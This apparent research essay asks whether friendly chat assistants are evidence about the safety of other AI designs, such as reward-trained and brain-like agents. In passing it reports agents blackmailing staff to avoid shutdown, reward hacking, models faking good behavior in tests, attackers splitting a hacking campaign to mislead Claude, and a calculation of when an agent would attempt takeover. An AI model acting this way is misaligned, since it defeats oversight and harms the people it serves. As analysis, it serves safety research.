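The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had just used a new version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and was surprised at how capable it had become while still being friendly and accepting correction. They wanted to work out how this should affect their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Presumably it should lower the estimate somewhat, but the most dangerous future systems may be of a different kind from Claude Code.

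The worry is easier to examine as an argument:

1. Most evidence about the safety of AI comes from chat assistants.
2. Companies selected assistants for being pleasant, easy to sell and easy to question, so assistants aren't typical of the AI systems people could build.
3. A system's dispositions depend on its design, including how developers train it.
4. Systems of some other design may become very powerful.
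5. So good behavior in assistants is weak evidence about how those systems would behave.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because two very different designs can share whatever makes one of them safe.

### What the safety tests cover

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Byrnes disagrees with them and so isn't a neutral observer, but the guess fits the recent research, most of which studies language models. Most of the evidence about other designs is older and comes from games and simulations.

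Safety tests of assistants may not show how even the same model behaves as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues this about the most common kind of test, which describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do or which action is right. In one example from TrustLLM, a set of tests cited more than 500 times, the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

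Developers turn a language model into an agent by putting it inside a scaffold, a program that feeds the model information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference this makes with a model whose developer is about to replace it. A researcher using a questionnaire would tell the model that it could secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced, and ask whether it would. An agent would instead see office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's new model and a folder of instructions for installing it. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself, or that doing so would be wrong. It would also act through a long series of commands, each of which might look harmless.

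Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it act more extraverted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers have mostly assumed, without showing it, that AI systems' test results match their behavior.

Some of the evidence they collect is not relevant. For instance, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds affect ability but not that they affect dispositions. More worryingly, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a prompt designed to trick them. In another experiment, agents built on models from all the leading developers blackmailed employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. The most relevant result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose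 models learned to cheat and then misbehaved more widely. After a misaligned model was given standard RLHF, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so someone who had run only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open how well a model's answers predict its actions. Their criticism also applies less to experiments in which models act, such as the one where a model sorted a user's email. Testing agents would therefore partly fix the problem, but not completely, because anyone with access to a released model can put it in a scaffold that its developer never tested. Training has the same problem, since the standard methods mostly reward a model for its answers to short prompts.

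A well-behaved model can also be part of a system that behaves badly. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (Kind, 2025) cites a hacking campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company. They also split the campaign into small tasks that looked innocent, which hid their purpose from Claude. Kind adds, more hopefully, that something has to coordinate such tasks. People seem to have done that here, but an AI coordinator would need access to much more of the plan, which would give a well-behaved one a reason to refuse.

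### What selection does to the evidence

Making an assistant behave well takes extra work, and Kind notes that developers can skip this work or undo what others have done. The assistants that people find reassuring are therefore the ones whose developers did this work. The public also sees only the versions that companies decided to release.

Suppose, for example, that a company keeps training new versions of an assistant and releases the first one that behaves well in its tests. If 90% of versions behave well, the company discards one version for every nine it releases. If only 10% do, it discards nine for every one it releases. Customers get a well-behaved assistant in both cases, so the released assistant is weak evidence of what this kind of training tends to produce. The discarded versions would be much stronger evidence, which is why it was so useful that Højmark and colleagues could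 study checkpoints of o3 that had received no safety training.

Researchers also study what they can study easily. They can ask an assistant thousands of questions in an afternoon, but finding out whether a recommender system manipulates its users requires records that outsiders rarely have.

However, selection will affect future systems too. A company that builds a powerful agent of some other design will still want customers to like it, and will presumably discard versions that lie to them. On this view, the pleasantness of today's assistants biases the evidence, but it also shows that companies can get pleasant behavior when they want it.

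This reply has two problems. First, companies can select only for what their tests detect, and a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave would pass the same tests as a kind one. Second, selection takes time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the first superintelligence of a new kind to take control before its makers deploy it, even internally. If so, customers' preferences would never affect it.

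### Do dispositions depend on design?

In one sense, evidence from assistants clearly does overlook more dangerous designs, since rewarding Llama for users' approval soon changed its behavior. But Llama's architecture stayed the same, so "design" here has to include the objective and the data, which may matter more than the type of network.

Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that expecting language models to resemble reinforcement learning agents because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. Nobody would judge the safety of ChatGPT by studying A\* search, a method for finding the shortest route through a network, even though that is also AI.

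Byrnes also makes a positive argument, based on where an AI's competence comes from. If an AI could found a company and run it for years by itself, Byrnes thinks only two explanations would work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who can do such things, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. A system of the second kind will use any means that work unless its designers prevent this. If they try to teach it that lying is bad by punishing the lies they catch, it learns to avoid getting caught.

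Byrnes supports this with the experience of people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems in the 2010s and found that the ones that worked were ruthless by default. But those systems mostly played games or controlled simulated bodies. An AI that runs a company would differ from the boat in CoastRunners at least as much as it differs from Claude, so if assistants are a poor guide to it, the boat may be too. Byrnes can answer that the boat and the future AI share the feature that matters, since both get their competence from maximizing an objective. That may be right, but then the boat is only an illustration, and the case rests on the theory that the future AI's competence will come from the same source.

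People are an awkward case for the theory, because Byrnes thinks human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to drives that evolution built into our reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend approves of us. A powerful AI with only the first might strap everyone to tables and keep them drugged. Adding the second might restrain it, because in people it leads to pride in being honest and helpful. If dispositions depend on design, as the argument assumes, a reward-based agent could in principle be kind, but nobody yet knows how to write either drive into a program so that it works as intended.

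### Turner's objection

If design matters that much, evidence about game agents shouldn't carry over easily to assistants either. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) complains that safety researchers worried for years about systems that maximize reward, then applied the same worries to language models without checking whether they still made sense.

Turner's main example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to which reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner, who wrote a PhD on reinforcement learning theory, calls this nonsense. In common methods, the change to a network's weights θ after action a in situation s is roughly

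Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s).

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, α is the learning rate, and A (the advantage) is how much better the action turned out than expected. An action that did 3 points better than expected is reinforced three times as strongly as one that did 1 point better. Reward therefore determines how strongly training reinforces each action, but nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

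Turner applies this to the boat, which circled because training directly reinforced circling. The older fear was that an AI would decide to take control of its reward signal even though nobody had ever rewarded it for doing so. That would be a failure of generalization, which has a different cause, and calling both "reward hacking" makes the boat look like evidence for the older fear when it isn't. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) similarly distinguishes hacking reward from seeking it. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of what was rewarding it. A model that decides against faking its test results only because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

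Turner also rejects the "counting argument" for scheming, which means faking good behavior in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith had argued that many goals could lead a model to scheme, while relatively few would make it behave well sincerely, so training is more likely to find a schemer, other things being equal. Turner quotes a reply by Belrose and Pope, who apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. Suppose a network has learned 80 of the 100 possible sums of two single digits. Each of the other 20 sums could have any answer from 0 to 18, so about 4 × 10²⁵ functions fit everything the network has learned, and only one of them gets every sum right. By that reasoning, networks should almost never learn to add, but in an experiment with four-digit sums, a network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. So counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training will find. Turner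 acknowledges that this removes one reason to expect scheming but doesn't show that scheming won't happen.

Andrew Brown's essay *Screaming in a windowless van* (2026) relays a similar complaint about AI companies, that their leaders based their ideas of what AI must become partly on the systems that came before transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Later evidence has weakened some of Turner's case. In 2024 Turner wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues have since found that a late checkpoint of o3 broke a promise far more often when it believed the grader would reward this, but vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. These mixed results fit Turner's more basic point that reward-seeking isn't part of the definition of reinforcement learning, and that researchers have to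 find out when it occurs.

Turner's optimism is also limited to language models with ordinary pretraining and light RLHF. The essay explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be agents. One reader asked about training an AI for an extremely long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until it learns to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though not one that obviously leads to disaster. Developers have since moved in that direction with RLVR, so a growing part of assistant training now falls outside the essay's scope.

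### Could another design become powerful?

The most disputed premise is about which kind of AI will matter. Byrnes expects it to be "brain-like AGI", a still unbuilt artificial general intelligence that would learn roughly as the human brain does. One part would choose actions, another would estimate future reward, and a third would predict what happens next. It would be closer to MuZero than to a chat assistant, and it wouldn't start by imitating text. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still describes the main threat as a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful.

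*Foom & Doom 1* gives the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. Humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, which is simple enough for the genome to specify. Byrnes thinks language models lack whatever made this possible and will never, for instance, build a company with a billion dollars a year in revenue entirely by themselves. He doesn't defend this belief in the essay and admits that it could be wrong.

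Byrnes guesses that training the new design from scratch to human level might take about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, "but who knows really". If he is right about the computing power and research effort, safety tests on large companies' language models could miss the dangerous system entirely. But nobody has found the algorithm yet. Byrnes notes that there are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them does anything like what a cortex can do. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is also looking beyond language models. He has co-founded a lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

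Those who disagree can point out that agents trained from scratch have had plenty of time to become general and haven't. OpenAI Five mastered a single game, hand-written programs beat deep reinforcement learning at NetHack, and Atari agents performed far worse when researchers made the games easier. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that the MuZero approach wasn't much use for the tasks people cared about, so language models dramatically outcompeted it. If something like MuZero returns, Greenblatt expects it to use a language model as a component. He also expects weaker versions to come first, which researchers could study.

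Byrnes largely agrees about today's reinforcement learning, and quotes a practitioner saying it "sucks, like a lot". The disagreement is over whether the algorithms are missing something that brains have. The failures of game agents show that nobody has found it yet, but they are poor evidence about what would happen if somebody did.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, roughly estimates the chance of a new approach using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One version gives the chance of a replacement within the next s years as s/(t + s). Transformers are nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an advance that big reaches 25% within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI except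 dates, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but a probability near zero is still hard to justify.

Alexander nevertheless thinks extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI. Companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, they will try the alternatives they already know about, and progress will continue with whichever works, starting from the level language models had reached.

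### If powerful AI does come from language models

Byrnes doesn't think superintelligence would be much safer if it came from language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If developers do get language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by making them search for whatever achieves a goal. In either case, Byrnes concludes, the most powerful AI won't get its abilities from imitating people, so it won't inherit their restraint.

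To explain the fork, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented language, science and industry without outside help. To do something similar, the models would have to keep deciding which new ideas were worth building on. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by their consequences. Over the centuries, what they learned this way would far outweigh what they had learned from human text.

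One reader replied that people in the box would also judge ideas by their consequences, without becoming ruthless, and asked why a model couldn't learn to work the same way by imitating them. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating someone who has just spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how that person learned it, at least not in a way that would carry over to new subjects. Researchers could test this claim.

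*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) argued that language models were relatively safe as long as they were trained only to predict text. That training didn't push them to plan ahead or to become much cleverer than the people they imitated, and their written reasoning was easy to follow. The paper argued that rewarding them for solving hard problems changes all of this. Training then favors whatever reasoning leads to the right answer, even if the written version is misleading.

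A reader objected that training models to reason in writing can make them safer. At a given level of ability, the reader argued, a weak text generator that reasons at length in words is better than a strong one that does everything internally. Developers could also paraphrase the reasoning occasionally to disrupt any hidden messages in it. The essay's author replied that it is wrong to compare models at the same level of ability, because reinforcement learning is what produces the dangerous level. The reader assumed that companies would build very capable models anyway and wanted the safest route, while the author wanted companies to stop before reaching that level.

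*Foom & Doom 2* argues that RLVR makes models more competent but also raises the proportion that would betray people if they could. Some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and fixing those bugs should make the increase smaller, though Byrnes doubts that it can reach zero. The evidence so far fits an effect that varies. Reinforcement learning made the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared game their tasks more often, but OpenAI also used it to improve a model's conduct.

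### How far does evidence carry?

Suppose designs A and B each had a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, and A has proved benign. How much should this lower our estimate of the chance that B is dangerous?

That depends on c, the probability that a single common cause settles both cases. If there is such a cause, A and B are either both dangerous or both benign, so B must be benign too. If there isn't, A reveals nothing about B, whose chance stays at 0.3. Therefore

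P(B is dangerous, given that A is benign) = c × 0 + (1 − c) × 0.3.

With c = 0.9 the chance falls to 0.03, but with c = 0.2 it falls only to 0.24. Two people who agree about how well assistants behave can therefore differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of the danger from another design, if they use these different values of c.

In practice, we know only that A passed some tests. Suppose a benign system always passes them and a dangerous one passes 40% of the time. After a pass, the chance that A is dangerous is (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.15. This value replaces the zero in the formula. The table also shows how likely A is to be dangerous if B proves dangerous.

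| Chance of a common cause (c) | B is dangerous, if A is benign | B is dangerous, if A only passed the tests | A is dangerous, if B proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Weak tests matter most to people who think c is high. At c = 0.9, weak tests make B look about five times as dangerous as it would if A were known to be benign. They make little difference at c = 0.2, because A is then poor evidence about B however well it is tested. So the criticism of questionnaires is mainly a problem for people who find assistants reassuring.

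The last column quantifies Turner's complaint. Someone who thinks c is 0.2 can dismiss Claude's friendliness as evidence about new designs, but should then also dismiss much of what the boat seems to show about Claude. Anyone who takes the boat as a serious warning about assistants needs a high c, and should therefore find friendly assistants reassuring about other designs. Byrnes is consistent, since *Foom & Doom 2* calls current language models basically fine.

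Much of the dispute is about c, which probably varies by disposition. Exploiting a flawed reward seems to have a common cause, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Boat-racing agents, simulated recommenders and coding agents have all done it. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks also persisted after a change in network type. c looks much lower for friendliness. If assistants are kind mostly because they learned from human text, that cause is absent in an agent that never learned from such text. The bad habits that assistants learn from reward may therefore be better evidence about other designs than their friendliness is.

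If Greenblatt is right that future agents will contain language models, c for friendliness goes up. But results don't always carry over even between language models, as the difference between o3 and Olmo shows.

Greenblatt also argues that safety methods might carry over even if dispositions don't. He expects RLHF, tools for examining a network's internal activity, and safeguards against misbehaving models to work on either kind of system. Byrnes doubts this for RLHF. A language model trained too hard for reward may start printing one word over and over, so penalizing it for moving away from the starting model makes it more useful as well as safer. An agent that gets all its abilities from reward has no competent starting model to stay close to, and limiting its training would leave it unable to do much. Byrnes also expects such an agent to keep learning as it works, so it would soon differ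 from the system that was tested before release.

Experiments could test some of this. Apollo Research and its co-authors have checked their method for measuring training pressures in several reinforcement learning setups, so far only with language models. If the method also predicted which traits spread among game agents, that would be a reason to raise c for those traits. Researchers could also train a series of models with progressively less human text and more reinforcement learning, and see whether their friendliness fades.

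## Which designs of this kind are being built, and do safety tests and laws reach them?

Nobody has built Byrnes's brain-like AGI, but some of the people behind the best-known game agents have raised a lot of money to try something similar. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover everything for itself, from basic motor skills to new science, without pretraining, imitation or human data.

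Huang and Lin work at Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, so they have a reason to sound excited. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) puts the company's value at $5.1 billion after Europe's largest ever seed round. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund, also invested, and it gives the startups it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported that four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined. Three of them had worked on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at StarCraft II. These announcements are about money, staff and aims, and even Huang and Lin call the timeline uncertain.

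Their main evidence that the approach can work is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. They report that the Elo rating rose from about 3,700 for an earlier version to over 5,000. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 1,300-point lead should lose about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind also changed the network's design between the two versions, so dropping the human games may not account for the whole gain. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most of what people would want from a superintelligence.

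At his new company, Oak Lab, Richard Sutton wants to build an agent that never stops learning and needs only about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarizes it, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it". The two companies seem to disagree about where an agent's experience should come from.

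Other new labs are harder to classify. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions Core Automation, whose founder, Jerry Tworek, helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and also thinks continuous learning is a missing piece. A company can pursue continuous learning and still begin by training on human text. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, has proposed an agent that uses a learned world model to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions that minimize a cost function. Such an agent needn't learn from reward as MuZero did, but someone still has to define the cost function.

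### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton had already made the case for this kind of AI together. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents never got from simulators, with one exact reward, to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models overtook them by being general. But a model rewarded for what human experts approve of can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. (Experts watching AlphaGo's move 37 thought it might be a mistake.)

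They would therefore replace many of these judgments with "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. An expert who approves a cake recipe is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward. Exam results, profits and heart rates are grounded too.

The agent would learn over months or years and could plan with a world model. A health assistant, for example, might predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's sleep and what the user would say to it afterwards. MuZero plans in a similar way from a Go position, but the assistant's model would have to predict a person. Simulated recommenders learned to change their users in this same setting.

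No single signal captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest optimizing on two levels. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a signal, such as steps walked or hours slept, and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximize r, while a second process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. (Silver and Sutton have a neural network in mind, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways.) If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward would change before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

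Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the safety plan would fail because choosing carefully among rewards doesn't help if every available one leads to dangerous behavior.

This could happen in a toy example that uses two of Byrnes's exploits and invented numbers. A user asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and the assistant's reward combines the user's steps and sleep.

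| What the assistant does | Steps recorded (thousands) | Hours of sleep recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user honestly | 8 | 7.5 |
| Attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker | 100 | 6.5 |
| Drugs the user | 1 | 14 |

Coaching scores higher than the paint shaker only if an hour of sleep is worth more than 92,000 steps, and higher than the drugs only if it is worth less than about 1,100. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so adjusting them only changes which exploit scores highest.

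A more flexible reward can rank coaching above drugging the user. Suppose it stops counting at 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, and treats an hour of sleep as worth 1,000 steps. Drugging the user then scores 9 and coaching scores 15.5, but running a paint shaker until the tracker shows 10,000 steps scores 16.5. The designers could add the user's feedback as another signal, but Byrnes points out that an agent could then force the user to give good feedback.

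Silver and Sutton could reply that a user would notice the paint shaker and complain. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward or the environment. In the discussion below the essay, he even expected this to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3. But an agent that plans well enough will plan around being switched off, much as someone packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. The main question is whether people can find and correct a bad reward before the agent can anticipate and prevent the correction.

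One possible solution is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might remove much of the motive for seizing control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method that discourages long-term strategies people can't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton see discovering such strategies as a benefit.

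Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene, and the systems might be harder to interpret. They also expect safety benefits. For example, an agent could notice that it was distressing people and change its behavior. This benefit depends on the agent's goal, because noticing distress is just as useful to an agent whose goal leads it to hide the cause.

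They also expect the real world to slow things down, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials. That seems right for drugs, but it's less reassuring for an agent that learns mostly in simulation, where practice can run much faster than real time.

Ineffable's plan, as its investors describe it, is also more extreme than the paper because it uses no human data. Silver and Sutton wanted a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning. An agent trained without any wouldn't understand a request to improve someone's fitness, so it would first have to learn what people mean, or its designers would have to write the reward themselves.

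### Robots and industrial control

The most capable robots tend to mix the two approaches. In Helix 02, which the company Figure introduced for its humanoid robots in January 2026, a model pretrained on images and language interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster network turns this into target positions for the joints, and a small controller keeps the robot balanced while it moves. Figure used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the balance controller. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also has one model that plans in words and another that turns the steps into movements.

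In these designs, the pretrained language model sets the goals. It breaks a person's request into steps, and the lower controller tries to carry out the movement commands it receives. The four-legged robot's controller accepts only three numbers, for speed and rate of turn, so it cannot represent a goal such as fetching a cup. If its training went wrong, the likely result would be an odd gait or a fall. A mistaken or harmful goal would more likely come from the language model, so evidence from chat assistants is more relevant to these robots than it may seem.

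That division could change. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has taken a pretrained robot model and trained it further on the results of its own attempts at tasks, so training by reward is no longer limited to balance.

Reinforcement learning has also been useful in industry. Silver and Sutton list data-center cooling among its successes and cite a 2016 DeepMind report of a 40% cut in Google's cooling bill. Engineers choose the goal of such a system and limit the equipment it can adjust. The obvious risks are a bad measurement or an unplanned situation, and either can be serious in a power station even if the controller has no model of people.

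### Which safety tests need language?

The simplest way to test an assistant is to ask it what it would do, which is impossible with MuZero or a walking controller. The closest substitute is to offer an agent many choices and infer its preferences, as Brown and Young did in their mazes. Developers could attach a language model to describe what the agent is doing, but the language model's descriptions might not match the reasons for the agent's actions.

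These agents also have no direct equivalent of the written reasoning that testers can read in an assistant. A program that searches leaves a record of the moves it considered and how it rated them, and in Go people can follow much of this. But MuZero predicts internal states that needn't look like a board, so a record of its search in a less familiar setting could be very hard to read. Reading written reasoning may also become less useful for agents that start out with language. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect agents to find more efficient ones.

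Training a model on written principles also requires it to understand language. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude using a document that describes how it should behave. A model has to know roughly what "honest" means before it can learn from an instruction to be honest. For an agent without language, designers have to turn the principle into a reward, a restriction on its actions or a set of demonstrations. Byrnes stresses that a reward function is computer code, so designers have to define honesty in terms of things a program can measure.

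A language model could do the measuring by judging the agent's behavior. Klissarov and colleagues did something like this in NetHack. The language model's judgments of progress helped their agent learn, but didn't stop it from reaching a false success by making its character hallucinate.

Probing works without language because a probe reads the network's internal activity. The best example is an agent that plays Sokoban, whose plans researchers could read and change. But they knew what to look for, because a plan in Sokoban consists of squares and directions, and the network's memory was laid out like the board. An agent that had worked out its own physics might use concepts that nobody has named, and researchers can't train a probe to find a concept they can't label.

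Altering the environment is the most widely useful test, since it requires only that the agent acts. Moving the coin in CoinRun revealed a problem that didn't show in the training score. Researchers can also remove obstacles, block the usual route or add a tempting shortcut, and they can do so thousands of times in a simulator, which is harder with a robot. Some of the best tests for assistants don't transfer to game agents. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its graders by training it on invented articles, which a game agent couldn't read.

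Oak Lab wants to build agents that never stop learning, and the results of all these tests could go out of date as such an agent changes. If each month of further learning had a 2% chance of changing the tested disposition, the chance that the result still held after three years would be 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. Developers would have to keep testing and decide in advance what result would make them switch the agent off.

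### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition would exclude a Go program or a walking controller.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on applying the definition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an "indicative criterion" under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft had suggested a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter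 duties.

A program that outputs Go moves or motor commands fails the second part of the criterion however much computing power went into it. The language models that direct robots would often pass. The difficult case is a very general agent without language, which would fail the indicative criterion but could still fit the Act's definition, because that depends on the range of tasks and doesn't require text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act covers such an agent, but the developer couldn't tell from the criterion alone that it might be covered.

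The computation thresholds may leave a bigger gap. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card. A card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 32 years to reach the lower threshold and about 3,200 years to reach the higher one. The guess may be far too low, and Ineffable doesn't seem to share it, since Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud. Still, a threshold based on how much computation language models need could miss a design that learns much more efficiently.

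The duties for general-purpose models also mostly begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which is late if the danger comes from a system still in training.

Other parts of the AI Act depend on how people use a system, and apply whether or not it processes language. The Act bans some kinds of harmful manipulation and treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical infrastructure. An industrial controller could therefore face stricter rules than a much more capable game agent.

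Recommenders also come under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess and reduce risks to things like elections and mental health, and submit to independent audits. Approved researchers can request data from these larger platforms.

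The law doesn't limit what a recommender is rewarded for or how far ahead it plans. But the right to data could help researchers look for the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans described, if the data include the order in which individual users received recommendations. The experiment on X suggests that the right to a different feed is less useful for someone whose opinions have already changed.

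The 2025 versions of the safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. An agent trained from scratch could in principle cross such a threshold, so these frameworks don't exclude it. But many of the tests behind them give a model written questions or tasks, and a newer company such as Ineffable isn't bound by another company's framework.

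### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, proposed a law aimed directly at this kind of system, focusing on agents that plan over a long horizon far more effectively than people. If such an agent tries to maximize a reward that people might one day withhold, it has a strong incentive to prevent them from withholding it. *Existential risks from AI?*, a blog post replying to the article, quotes the article's example of an agent rewarded for making money on an online retail platform.

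Cohen and colleagues recommend that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The article's abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. Their proposal is much stricter than requiring safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that testers may have to give an agent a real chance to escape human control to find out whether it would.

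A simple calculation shows why a safer test could be misleading. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day by cooperating, would earn 10 a day if it took control, and would earn nothing after a failed attempt. If it maximizes expected total reward, it should try to take control when its chance of success is above 10%. It would therefore cooperate in a secure test where the chance is 1%, but try to take control if the chance later rose to 50%. An agent that would never try to take control would also cooperate in the test, so the result wouldn't distinguish between the two.

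This argument needs an agent that understands its situation and plans far ahead, so it doesn't apply to the boat in CoastRunners. Turner would also object that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this objection by extending their argument to long-term planning agents, whatever their goals. They still have to show that a particular training method produces such planning, or regulators won't know which projects to stop.

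*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also objects to using training computation to decide what to regulate, because limits on it can miss agents that do their planning when they run. KataGo, for example, can search 4,096 lines of play per move or ten million with the same trained network, and the extra search adds nothing to the computation used in training. The paper proposes that regulators look instead at the sequences of actions an agent can take on its own. That would cover a modest model with a powerful planning program around it, but regulators would have to inspect how people run the agent, which is harder than checking a company's training records.

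The boundary has also become less clear since 2024. Developers now train language models with RLVR on long tasks, so a "long-term planning agent" could be an assistant that plans a software project over several days. A ban that covered these assistants would stop much of the industry's current work, while a ban limited to agents trained from scratch would miss assistants that had learned to plan just as well.
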